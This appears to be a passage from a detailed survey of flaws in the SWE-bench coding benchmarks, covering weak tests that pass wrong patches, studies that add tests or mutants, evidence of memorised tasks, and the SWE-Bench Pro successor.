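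The thesis reports that removing both groups of patches lowers the agent's resolved rate from 12.47% to 4.58%. Removing only the patches that passed weak tests would lower it to about 9.4%. The thesis also presents a tool that detects leaked solutions with 86% accuracy and another that adds tests and reduces the number of suspicious patches by 19%.

### Comparing passing patches with the human fix

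Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break another part of the project unnoticed. Wang and colleagues first ran all of each project's existing test files, excluding unstable tests and tests of coding style, and found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed a test that the gold patch passed. Counting these as failures lowered the agents' resolved rates by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points. These false passes are hard to dispute because the projects' own developers wrote the tests.

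PatchDiff is a tool for finding further errors by comparing each passing patch with the reference patch. It runs the existing tests and records which functions lead to the changed code. It then prompts a language model with both patches to write a test of one of those functions that passes with one patch and fails with the other. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing patches.

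A difference isn't necessarily an error, so Wang and colleagues read a sample of 77 of these patches. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, which wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation turned off. The agent removed the error by skipping the coordinate check whenever evaluation was off. SymPy would then also accept points with imaginary coordinates, a case the hidden tests didn't cover.

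An undecided patch was for the plotting library Matplotlib, which crashed when users saved certain figures in Python's pickle format. With the agent's patch, a reloaded figure lacks its canvas, the object that draws it, but with the gold patch the canvas is still available. The issue requires only that the crash stop, so either behaviour might be acceptable.

Wang and colleagues estimate from the sample that 11.0% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates resolved rates by 6.4 percentage points on average (6.2 in their abstract). This estimate treats all 51 undecided patches as correct. If they were all wrong, the share would be about 31%. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from issues with too little detail to determine what a correct fix should do.

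### UTBoost: more tests and a better log reader

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to add tests to SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite. The model picked the files, functions and lines where new tests belonged, then wrote the tests. If the gold patch and an agent's passing patch gave different results on a new test, two of the researchers reviewed the case by hand.

One task, from the charting library seaborn, is to fit a curve to data with missing values. In the original test, every point with missing data lacks both *x* and *y*. One agent removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the resulting lists had different lengths. A new test in which only an *x* value was missing exposed the mistake.

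Yu, Zhu and colleagues found 36 tasks with insufficient tests, 26 of them in SWE-bench Verified. They also found 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had passed. Their new tests exposed only some of these. The others had passed because of a fault in the program that reads test results from the log. Django sometimes prints a test's name on one line and its description and result on the next. The program then recorded the description, such as "Regression for #9362", as the test's name, and had no result under the real name. Errors of this kind affected 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Across those 500 tasks, the new tests exposed 92 wrong patches and the corrected program exposed 79, for a total of 169 after removing duplicates.

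The effect on scores was small. The leading agent on SWE-bench Verified fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, which tied it with the agent that had been second.

### SWE-ABS: inventing wrong patches to improve the tests

UTBoost can test only the mistakes that agents have already made. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, also invent mistakes of their own. Their system uses GPT-5 and works in seven steps:

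1. **Write extra tests.** The model reads the issue, the gold patch and the original tests, and writes new tests for unusual inputs.
2. **Remove details of the gold patch.** The model looks for tests that demand an exact message or order that the issue doesn't require, and loosens them. In one task from the astronomy library Astropy, a new test had required a complete error message. The looser version checks only for a few key words and the names of the columns involved.
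3. **Find the code that the fix affects.** A program starts from the lines that the gold patch changed and follows the variables in both directions, to the lines that supply their values and the lines that use them. It stays within the same function or class.
4. **Cover the missed lines.** A coverage tool shows which of these lines the tests never run, and the model writes tests that run them.
5. **Invent wrong patches.** The model changes the gold patch so that it behaves incorrectly but still passes the original tests. Programmers call such altered versions mutants.
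6. **Sort the mutants.** Three language-model judgements, decided by majority vote, determine whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it really behaves differently from the gold patch.
7. **Correct the tests.** If a wrong mutant passes, the model writes a test to catch it. If an equivalent one fails, the model loosens the test that rejected it.

Another Astropy task shows why running a line isn't enough to test it. A file reader must accept commands in upper or lower case, including the word "NO", which marks missing data. The gold patch converts each word to capitals before comparing it, while a mutant accepts only "NO" and "no". The original tests run the altered line but use only those two spellings, so they miss the mutant, which a test with "No" would catch.

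Most of the effect comes from the first batch of tests. They alone rejected at least one patch that had passed in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for the missed lines raised this to 198, and adding tests based on the mutants raised it to 251. The average drop in resolved rate grew from 10.3 points to 11.3 and then 14.6.

### A password that isn't text

One of the 251 tasks concerns a Django command that opens PostgreSQL, a database program. The issue asks Django to start the program with Python's `subprocess.run` and to pass the password in the environment variable `PGPASSWORD`. Python accepts only text as an environment variable's value, so the gold patch sets the variable to `str(passwd)`, which converts any value to text. An agent built on the model Doubao-Seed-Code set it to `passwd`, without the conversion.

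| Password in the test | Value with the gold patch | Value with the agent's patch | Agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text `'secret'` (original test) | `'secret'` | `'secret'` | Pass |
| The number `123456` (new test) | `'123456'` | `123456` | Fail |

The original test uses only a text password, for which the two patches behave identically. The new test rejects 25 patches that had passed.

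Whether those 25 patches are wrong is debatable. A user who enters a numeric password without quotation marks would get an error, and a careful programmer might prevent that. But the request to use `PGPASSWORD` doesn't mention such passwords, and the patches work for any password entered as text. Some reviewers would call this a missed edge case, and others would say the new test enforces a choice made in the gold patch.

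### What SWE-ABS did to the scores

Yu, Cao and colleagues applied the new tests to 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The top agent, TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. The second-place agent, live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro, fell to 65.4% and took the lead.

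All 30 agents changed rank, but only 8.4 points had separated the first from the thirtieth on the original tests, so a few tasks could move an agent several places. The old and new rankings were still similar, with a correlation of 0.82, where 1 means the same order.

In a separate comparison of 29 models that all used the same simple scaffold, the new tests rejected between 21% and 34% of each model's passing patches, with no clear trend from weak models to strong ones. The scaffold seemed to matter more than the model's strength. The tests rejected 23% of Gemini 3 Pro's passing patches in the simple scaffold and 16% in live-SWE-agent. The comparison doesn't include the models that now score around 96%, whose share of false passes may be different.

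The same method rejected passing patches in 97 of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, so difficult tasks can have weak tests too.

### STING: a gap in the tests and a wrong patch

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) present a similar system, STING, in *Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?* A program makes small mechanical changes to the gold patch, such as replacing "equal" with "not equal", and GPT-5-mini writes ten plausible but faulty versions of each patch. Li and colleagues removed variants that appeared equivalent to the gold patch and ran the original tests on the rest. At least one variant passed in 385 of the 500 tasks, or 77%.

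They examined a sample of 77 of these tasks to see what the tests had missed. In 56% of them, the tests covered too few inputs. In 19%, they did not run some of the code that the fix had changed. In 17%, they ran the right code but checked too little of the result. In the remaining 8%, the tests did not cover conditions that a program might meet in practice, such as a `PGPASSWORD` variable that is already set.

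Li and colleagues then had the model write tests to catch the surviving variants, and kept 1,014 tests covering 211 tasks. With these tests, the resolved rates of ten leading agents fell by only 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points.

One rejected patch was for Django's `escape()` function, which replaces special characters with codes so that text is safe to show on a web page. The task was to change one of these codes. A second function, `urlize()`, has to turn the codes back into characters when it builds links. TRAE's agent changed only `escape()`, so `urlize()` still looked for the old code. The original tests checked `escape()` by itself, while the new test passes text through both functions.

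A surviving variant shows that some wrong patch could pass a task's tests, but agents may seldom write that patch, so the 77% figure is compatible with the fall in scores. If 77 of 100 tasks had gaps in their tests, and an agent submitted a wrong patch that passed in one of every ten of those tasks, it would have about eight false passes. Some of the surviving variants may also be correct, since the filters for equivalent variants aren't perfect.

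### Why the estimates differ

The percentages in these studies have different denominators. UTBoost's new tests rejected 15.7% of the passing patches for the 26 SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests it had found insufficient. SWE-ABS rejected 19.78% of the passing patches across all tasks. On the same basis, STING rejected 329 of about 3,850 patches, or 8.5%.

The studies also tested different agents. *SWE-Bench+* studied a single early agent on the full SWE-bench, before anyone had screened the tasks. Wang and colleagues studied agents that resolved 53% to 62% of SWE-bench Verified, while SWE-ABS and STING covered agents that resolved more than 70%.

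Several agents appear in both SWE-ABS and STING, so the choice of agents doesn't explain the gap between them. Yu, Cao and colleagues also ran UTBoost's tests on their patches. The table shows five agents' resolved rates under each set of tests.

| Agent | Original tests | UTBoost | STING | SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE + Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 77.8% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent + Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 76.8% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
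| EPAM AI/Run | 76.8% | 76.2% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 75.6% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 75.8% | 69.0% | 61.8% |

(Li and colleagues print 71.4% for TRAE, but the 32 patches they rejected leave 72.4%.)

Scores fall by an average of 0.8 points with UTBoost, 7.0 with STING and 14.4 with SWE-ABS. These differences must come from the tests themselves. STING keeps a new test only if it catches a surviving variant, and then applies further filters. SWE-ABS starts with a broad set of tests for unusual inputs, which need not catch any particular mutant. It also uses a stronger model, which may find more real errors. The totals can't show whether SWE-ABS finds more wrong patches or rejects more correct ones. Independent reviewers could find out by reading a sample of the patches that SWE-ABS rejects and STING accepts.

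The false-pass rate *p* defined earlier is the share of wrong solutions that pass, which differs from all of these percentages. TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code failed 106 tasks on the original tests, and SWE-ABS rejected another 83 of its patches. If all 189 were wrong, the original tests passed 83 of 189 wrong solutions, so *p* was 44%. On the same assumption, using STING's 32 rejections instead gives 23%. Both rates are much higher than the share of passing patches that are wrong, because a strong agent produces few wrong solutions.

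### Do the new tests reject correct fixes?

The main objection to generated tests is that they may be too strict, because a language model that reads the gold patch while writing them can easily turn details of the patch into requirements.

SWE-ABS has two safeguards against this, in steps 2 and 7, but when Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 tasks by hand, they still found overly strict ones in 53. One of these tasks is to make the testing tool pytest display binary data without crashing. The gold patch happens to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters, and a generated test required every solution to stay within that limit.

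They corrected the tests for these 53 tasks before calculating the main results. Even without these tasks, SWE-ABS still rejects 1,683 patches (15.2%), and resolved rates fall by an average of 11.2 points. The overly strict tests found in the inspection therefore can't explain most of the effect.

Tests that the inspection missed could still matter. Yu, Cao and colleagues also examined 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. Their conference slides give 46% and 29%, with moderate agreement between the reviewers (a kappa of 0.67). But the reviewers sorted the patches by type of error and had no category for correct patches, so the exercise doesn't estimate how many rejections were mistaken.

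STING's checks are more direct. Li and colleagues rewrote each gold patch in ways that shouldn't affect its behaviour, such as renaming variables or replacing one kind of loop with another. They discarded any test that a rewritten version failed, and used a language model to remove other tests that seemed tied to the gold patch. These filters removed 23% of the candidate tests, but they can't catch every overly strict one. For example, a rewritten version of the pytest fix would still shorten its output to 42 characters, so it would pass a test that requires that length.

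Two of the researchers then read 66 of the 329 rejected patches and judged them all invalid, although the paper mentions one ambiguous case elsewhere. Even if that patch was correct, a sample of this size suggests that at most about 8% of STING's rejections were mistaken. However, the reviewers were checking their own system, and they were more confident than Wang and colleagues, who couldn't judge 51 of 77 patches. STING's filters may have removed most of the doubtful cases, or its reviewers may have relied more on the gold patch as the standard.

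UTBoost's two reviewers likewise checked their own system's findings. Wang and colleagues were the most cautious, counting a patch that differed from the gold patch as wrong only if they could identify the requirement it broke. Their 11.0% is a reasonable low estimate for the agents they studied.

All these studies retested only patches that had already passed, so they didn't correct any cases where the original tests had rejected a correct patch. TRAE's true solve rate could therefore be above 62.2% even if SWE-ABS was right about every patch it rejected.

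## Memorised repositories: evidence that models have seen the answers

A patch can be correct, pass thorough tests and still come from memory. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are public, and most of the fixes have been in the projects' code for years. Safeguards that stop a model from retrieving fixes at test time can't prevent it from memorising them in training. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) acknowledges that its own safeguards have this limit.

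The charge that models have memorised SWE-bench combines three claims:

- **Recall:** a model can produce details of a task or its fix without seeing the code.
- **A higher score:** this knowledge lets the model solve tasks that it would otherwise fail.
- **Overstated skill:** the model would do worse on comparable work that it has never seen.

Whether a model has memorised a repository, whether that raised its score, and whether the score overstates its usefulness are separate questions that each need their own evidence. A model may remember the fix for a bug that it could have fixed anyway, in which case recall adds nothing to its score. Familiarity with Django may raise a score and also help people who work on Django. If so, the higher score doesn't overstate the model's usefulness to them.

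### What models can recite

For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on every task in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details, and could change the prompts or write the opening words of the tested model's reply. One judge model rated how much new information each reply contained, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer. All three tested models reproduced parts of some tasks or fixes, and OpenAI published one example from each.

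The clearest example concerns the Django username bug described earlier. GPT-5 prompted Gemini 3 Flash for the task and the patch, giving it only the ID, `django__django-11099`. Gemini changed `$` to `\Z` in both patterns, as the gold patch does, and gave the correct line numbers. It couldn't have derived the fix from the ID, which doesn't suggest usernames. Its version of the issue was less accurate, because it proposed the pattern that Django eventually merged, whereas Grosse had also suggested changing the opening `^`.

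GPT-5.2 received part of an issue title, which said that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is `None`. It produced the two lines that the gold patch adds, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention. OpenAI describes this as the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines before the step where Django looks for the login name under other keywords, such as `email`, while the gold patch puts them after it. GPT-5.2's version would therefore reject a valid login that used such a keyword.

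Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment and four lines of code from Astropy word for word. The gold patch deletes those lines, so any agent could read them in the old code. The prompt had also mentioned that the fix stopped an automatic conversion. This shows that the model had memorised part of Astropy, but not that it had memorised anything unavailable to an agent.

OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate this for other models in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. Human experts first gave a model the task's ID and a few facts from the issue, then revealed more of the issue round by round, and judged whether the replies contained details missing from the prompts. Each model showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of tasks. That figure includes naming the right file, which a programmer who knows the project could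 often guess. On more than 18% of tasks, the models recalled part of the patch or the tests, which are harder to guess.

### Finding the file without the code

An earlier study, *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025), measured recall against comparison tasks. It gave ten models the name of a project and the text of an issue, but no code or list of files, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 did best on SWE-bench Verified, with 76% accuracy.

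Some issues mention a file path or contain an import statement that reveals one, so Liang and colleagues also reported results without those issues. The table shows accuracy averaged across the ten models.

| Source of the issues | Number | All issues | Issues with no path or import |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Other tasks from SWE-bench | 200 | 63.5% | 56.8% |
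| Newer issues from the same projects | 217 | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 245 | 50.4% | 37.4% |

Liang and colleagues see memorisation of both individual tasks and the 12 projects. The evidence for memorised tasks is stronger. On newer issues from the same projects, accuracy fell by almost 20 points, to about the level for the seven projects outside the 12. If the models had only learned how Django and the rest of the 12 arrange their files, accuracy should have stayed about the same.

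The newer issues may also be harder to locate in the code, or come from a different mix of the 12 projects. Some of their fixes may be in the training data too, because Liang and colleagues chose issues from after SWE-bench was collected rather than after each model was trained. The small gap between SWE-bench Verified and the rest of SWE-bench could easily be due to chance, so there is little sign that models know the 500 Verified tasks, which are the best known, better than the others.

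In another test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured the share of five-token sequences in the answer that also appear in the real code. For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on the other projects.

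Fixing a function usually leaves most of it unchanged, so much of this overlap may come from memory of the old code. Liang and colleagues therefore compared each answer with both the buggy and the fixed versions. On SWE-bench Verified, the Claude models' answers were closer to the fixed version by a few percentage points. On the newer issues, most models' answers were closer to the buggy version. The difference is small, but it suggests that models remember the fixes in addition to the projects.

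In a third test, models saw only the lines before each change in the gold patch. The share of tasks in which they completed at least one change exactly ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus. Some changes are short enough to guess, and Liang and colleagues didn't run this test on unfamiliar code for comparison, so the 31.6% can't be read as a memorisation rate.

These tests support the claim that models can recall tasks, but none of them involved an agent fixing a bug, so they can't measure how much recall adds to a resolved rate.

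### A parameter from a later version of Django

OpenAI's audit contains one case in which memory almost certainly helped. Django task 14725 is to add a way to stop certain forms from creating new database records. The hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, a name the issue doesn't give. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had an `edit_only` parameter, probably from version 4.1 or 4.2, and that the code it was given might predate that. Django did add the parameter in 4.1, and GPT-5.2 seems to have learned the name from the release notes.

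This was one of the 31 near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved. Those tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of its score, though memorisation may not explain all of them. OpenAI says it found evidence that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but does not say how much more likely. Memorisation may also have helped with ordinary tasks, where a correct patch would not raise suspicion.

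### The same repository under other names

To measure the effect on scores, Chen and colleagues changed how a repository looks without changing what it does. If an agent relies on what it remembers about Django, it should do worse when Django no longer looks familiar. Their system, SchrodingerRepo, makes four kinds of change:

1. **Rewording the issue.** One language model rewrites the description and another checks that no requirement has disappeared. An engineer then reviews the result.
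2. **Changing names.** The system gives new names to the project's files, folders, classes and functions. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`, and "Query" would then become "Ledger" in other names too. Names from Python itself and from outside libraries stay the same. The real files keep their old names, and a translator converts everything the agent reads and every command it sends.
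3. **Reordering code.** Functions and classes move to new positions within a file. The system keeps any definition that another one needs at loading time ahead of it.
4. **Rewriting code near the bug.** A model rewrites the code around the future fix so that it looks different but behaves the same, bug included.

Chen and colleagues ran the task's tests after reordering or rewriting the code, and kept a version only if the existing functions still worked and the bug was still there. They limited both changes to files or code that the gold patch touches, because transforming whole repositories would have cost too much.

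Each model worked in the same simple scaffold, and the results for the altered repositories are averages over three random versions.

| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Names changed | Code reordered | Code rewritten | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% |
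| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | – | – | – | 42.3% |

With all four changes, scores on the full benchmark fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points. Gemini's score fell by 14.4 points, but this isn't comparable with the other results because Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall. The models kept 75% to 92% of their original scores, so most of their success didn't depend on familiar names or layout.

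Changing names had the largest effect by far, accounting for the whole fall for DeepSeek-v4-Flash and 7.4 of the 8.4 points lost by GPT-5.1. Rewording the issue made no difference to two of the three models tested, so the agents don't seem to have relied on recognising a task's exact wording.

Agents also took more actions in the altered repositories. GPT-5.4-mini's average rose from 11.3 to 19.8, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 46.2 to 99.8. Most of the additional actions (81.6% and 83.6%, respectively) involved moving around the repository, searching, reading, and running small experiments, while the rest involved editing and testing. These shares would be more informative alongside those from ordinary runs, since agents always spend many of their actions looking for the right code.

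One Django task illustrates the difference. Django generates a method that returns the readable label for a field's value, and the bug was that this method overwrote versions users had written. With the original names, the agent searched for `get_.*_display` in `django/db/models/` and soon found the faulty line. In the altered repository, the same code was in `storage_engine/object_models/`, and the method's name followed the pattern `render_%s_label`. The agent had to list files, search widely and build a small example to confirm what the code did. It took 217 actions instead of 37 and produced the same patch.

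Poor names, as well as memory, could explain these results. `LedgerSuite` is a poor name for something that handles database queries, so a skilled engineer who had never seen Django would also find it harder to understand than `QuerySet`. But a model might still recognise Django behind the new names and recall the fix, in which case the fall would understate the role of memory.

### Nineteen tasks out of 110

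Chen and colleagues tested whether the changes make tasks inherently harder. They ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks dating from after its release, so it can't have seen the fixes in training.

| Tasks | Solved, original | Solved, all four changes | Actions, original | Actions, all four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500) | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.3 | 19.8 |
| Newer tasks (110) | 17.27% | 17.27% | 15.8 | 17.1 |

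The model solved 19 of the newer tasks with or without the changes. Chen and colleagues conclude that the changes don't make tasks harder to solve, but 19 tasks are too few to support such a firm conclusion.

On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost 24% of its solved tasks. The same proportional loss here would be four or five tasks. The uncertainty depends on how many tasks changed between solved and failed, which the paper doesn't report. If five changed in each direction, the standard error of the difference would be √10/110, or 2.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval would extend 5.6 points, or about six tasks, on either side of zero. A loss of four or five tasks would be within that range.

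The control is better at ruling out a fall of 11.2 points, the size of the one on SWE-bench Verified, which would have meant failing 12 of the 19 tasks the model had solved. But the low starting score also limits how far the score could fall, because only those 19 tasks could be lost. They were probably among the easiest, where finding the right code matters least.

The number of actions is more convincing. The changes raised the average number of actions by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but only 8% on the newer tasks. If the new names were only confusing, they should have slowed the agent on both. The agent also took fewer actions on the original SWE-bench Verified than on the newer tasks, and slightly more once the names had changed, as we would expect if it normally skips much of the searching in projects it knows. However, the newer tasks also come from different projects and are much harder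 for this model, so exposure isn't the only difference.

These results make it likely that familiarity raises scores on SWE-bench Verified, perhaps by several points. A better control would use a few hundred new tasks that the model solves about half the time, ideally from the same 12 projects. It would also help separate knowledge of a project from knowledge of a particular fix, both of which SchrodingerRepo removes at once.

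### Sorting tasks by whether the fix survived

In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) left the tasks unchanged, flagged those whose fixes were probably in a model's training data, and compared the model's score on the rest with its overall score. Their method has two stages.

The first stage checks whether a project was in the training data. Wu and colleagues look for snippets that recur within the project and contain a word that is rare elsewhere and hard to guess from what comes before. They give the model the beginning of each snippet and count how often it supplies the missing word. Let *P*₀ be the chance of a correct answer from a model that never saw the project. The probability of at least *k* correct answers in *n* attempts is then

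Σ C(*n*, *i*) *P*₀^*i* (1 − *P*₀)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*.

With *P*₀ = 0.1 and 20 snippets, such a model would get two right on average and six or more only about 1% of the time. Six correct answers would therefore be good evidence that the project was in the training data. The full method also gives more weight to rarer and less predictable words.

The second stage searches the project's code, as it stood when the model's training data ended, for each part of the gold patch, without querying the model. If every part has a close match, it flags the task. In unclear cases, it puts the later code into the old version and runs the task's tests.

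Wu and colleagues validated the method on three open models with known training data. For StarCoder2 on SWE-bench Verified, it flagged 98% of the contaminated tasks and 9% of the clean ones. For commercial models, the first stage found every project in every model's training data, so only the second stage determined which tasks to flag.

"Contaminated" therefore means that the fix was still in the project when training data collection ended, and "clean" usually means that someone had rewritten or removed it by then. A removed fix could still have been in the training data, through an older copy of the project, the pull request, or SWE-bench itself. A model could also have been trained on a surviving fix without retaining it. All of the top ten agents failed on 30 of the flagged tasks, most often because they looked for the bug in the wrong place.

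### Fewer flagged tasks, more hard ones

The top ten agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in October 2025 had resolved rates that were 5.2% to 11.8% lower, in relative terms, on the unflagged tasks than on the full benchmark. The largest drop was for OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet, from 70.4% to 62.1%.

Removing the flagged tasks also makes the benchmark harder. The developers estimated in 2024 that 42 of the 500 tasks (8.4%) take one to four hours, but the share is higher among the unflagged tasks, at 25 of 174 (14.4%). The last column of the table shows how much this matters by applying each agent's success rates for short and long tasks on the full benchmark to the mix of the two in the unflagged group.

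| Agent | All 500 tasks | 174 unflagged tasks | Expected from task length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE + Doubao-Seed | 78.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| OpenHands + Claude 4 Sonnet | 70.4% | 62.1% | 67.3% |

Task length explains 2.5 of the 4.1 points that TRAE lost and 3.1 of the 8.3 points that OpenHands lost. The rest could be due to memorisation, or to differences in difficulty that the four time categories miss. A long patch is less likely to survive intact than a one-line patch, because every part of it must remain. Code that developers keep rewriting may also be harder to fix.

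Wu and colleagues report that the effect grows with difficulty. On tasks of one to four hours, all ten agents did at least 20% worse on the unflagged tasks. But the numbers are small. TRAE solved 19 of the 42 tasks of this length and 9 of the 25 unflagged ones, when the same rate would have given about 11. The agreement among the ten agents is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all attempted nearly the same 25 tasks.

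The falls were larger on the 128 Java tasks of another benchmark, Multi-SWE-bench, where they averaged 27% for the top ten agents. The largest was 55.9%, for SWE-agent with Llama-4, which solved 20 of the 128 tasks but only 4 of the 58 unflagged ones, compared with about nine expected from its overall rate. The mix of easy, medium and hard tasks explains almost none of this difference, so memory is a more plausible cause here than on SWE-bench Verified. But 55.9% is the most extreme of ten results, and it reflects a shortfall of only five tasks.

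On SWE-bench Verified, the effect also shrank from a relative fall of 42.5% for a 2023 model to 5.2% for a 2025 model. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models generalise better. A difference in difficulty would produce the same pattern, since strong models fail fewer of the hard tasks. Memorisation alone explains it less well, because Liang and colleagues found that newer Claude models reproduced more of the gold patches.

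Testing a model whose training ended before the fixes existed could settle the matter. If it also did worse on the unflagged tasks, those tasks must be harder.

### Developers' own screens

Model developers can look for memorised tasks and check whether removing them changes a comparison between models. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. According to the release note quoted in a blog post, *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, Anthropic flagged some SWE-bench tasks for memorisation, but the model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 held when those tasks were excluded. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* gives that lead as 64.3% to 53.4% on SWE-bench Pro.

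The 64.3% score includes the flagged problems, and the note doesn't list them or give a score without them. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic excluded the flagged problems from its headline figures, but the note says only that the lead held.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, also from April, gives more detail. The screen scores each problem for signs of memorisation, and a separate rule detects comments copied word for word. If a problem is flagged for any model, Anthropic removes it for all models. At the main threshold of 0.7, the screen removed 8% to 15% of problems, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points. Before filtering, its lead on SWE-bench Pro was 24.4 points.

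Even a lead that comes entirely from memorisation can survive such a filter. A script on GitHub, kmdupr33's *anthropic-error*, simulates an older model that solves 80% of tasks and a newer one that solves another 10% only because it memorised them. With the script's made-up memorisation scores and a threshold of 0.7, about a third of the memorised gains would escape the filter, and the lead would shrink from 10 points to about 4.5. A lead that falls by 3.5 points from 24.4 is therefore much harder to explain by memorisation alone than one that halves.

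Even with a good filter of this kind, comparing two models from one developer can support the claim that the newer one is better, but not that either score is accurate. Both models may have trained on much the same code, and memorisation could raise both scores equally.

### When familiarity is useful

Knowing a popular library is part of a programmer's skill. Companies that build websites with Django want an engineer or agent that already knows where to find Django's username rules. SchrodingerRepo changes the names, which removes an advantage that an agent would still have in that kind of work, so the lower score isn't necessarily more accurate.

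This defence applies better to general knowledge of a project than to knowledge of later changes to it. An agent fixing a new bug in Django can't remember the fix, because nobody has written it yet. GPT-5.2's knowledge of `edit_only` was useful only because the benchmark used a version of Django that predated it.

Familiarity also helps less with private code. Epoch AI doubts that results on SWE-bench Verified carry over to closed-source projects, partly because of contamination and partly because the benchmark covers mostly simple bugs in a few well-known repositories. SchrodingerRepo's scores may be closer to what an agent would achieve on private code, though private projects normally have meaningful names. No study described here compares known and unknown code of equal difficulty, so it remains uncertain how far SWE-bench Verified overstates general skill. Newly collected tasks come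 closer to allowing that comparison, but they may also differ in difficulty.

Another reply is that agents' passing patches often differ considerably from the gold patch. Raghavendra and colleagues compared the two on the refactoring tasks in SWE Atlas, which ask agents to reorganise code without changing its behaviour. They divided the number of added lines the two patches share by the number of distinct added lines across both, so an exact copy would score 1. The average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. They conclude that the agents wrote their own solutions rather than reproducing the gold patches.

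This is good evidence against word-for-word copying on that benchmark, but its patches are about 30 times as long as those in SWE-bench Verified and much harder to memorise. A different patch also doesn't rule out help from memory, because an agent might have memorised only which file to change, or a single name such as `edit_only`, and written the rest itself.

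## SWE-Bench Pro: a successor recommended, retracted and repaired

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Five months later it withdrew the recommendation, and by the autumn two teams had separately repaired the benchmark. SWE-Bench Pro was meant to avoid its predecessor's faults by using longer tasks, fuller instructions and code that models were less likely to have seen.

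### Longer tasks and fuller instructions

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, notes that 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need a change of only one or two lines, and it excludes such small changes. The average gold patch in SWE-Bench Pro changes 107 lines in 4.1 files, compared with about 33 lines in the original SWE-bench. The tasks come from business applications, consumer apps and developer tools written in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. No project supplies more than 100 tasks, so no single project dominates as Django does in SWE-bench Verified.

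Deng and colleagues took each task from a pair of consecutive commits. Commit messages often give little detail about what a change should do, so people wrote a fuller description for each task. Each description has a problem statement in the style of a GitHub issue and a list of requirements that cover details the hidden tests check. If the tests call new functions or classes, an interface section lists their names.

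One task comes from Open Library, a project to create a web page for every book. The agent must add Google Books as a source of book data. The requirements include the name of a new function, `stage_from_google_books`, and a rule that the code must log a warning and skip a book if the search returns more than one match. An agent that had to guess the function's name could fail for the same reason as in the pylint task described earlier.

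GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks when given the added details, but 8.4% with the problem statement alone. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid alternative solutions. Some of it may have occurred because the agents no longer knew everything they had to build. A fair grade depends on whether the description includes every detail that the tests check.

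### Three sets and a licence

The 1,865 tasks form three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Projects | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Tasks and results are public |
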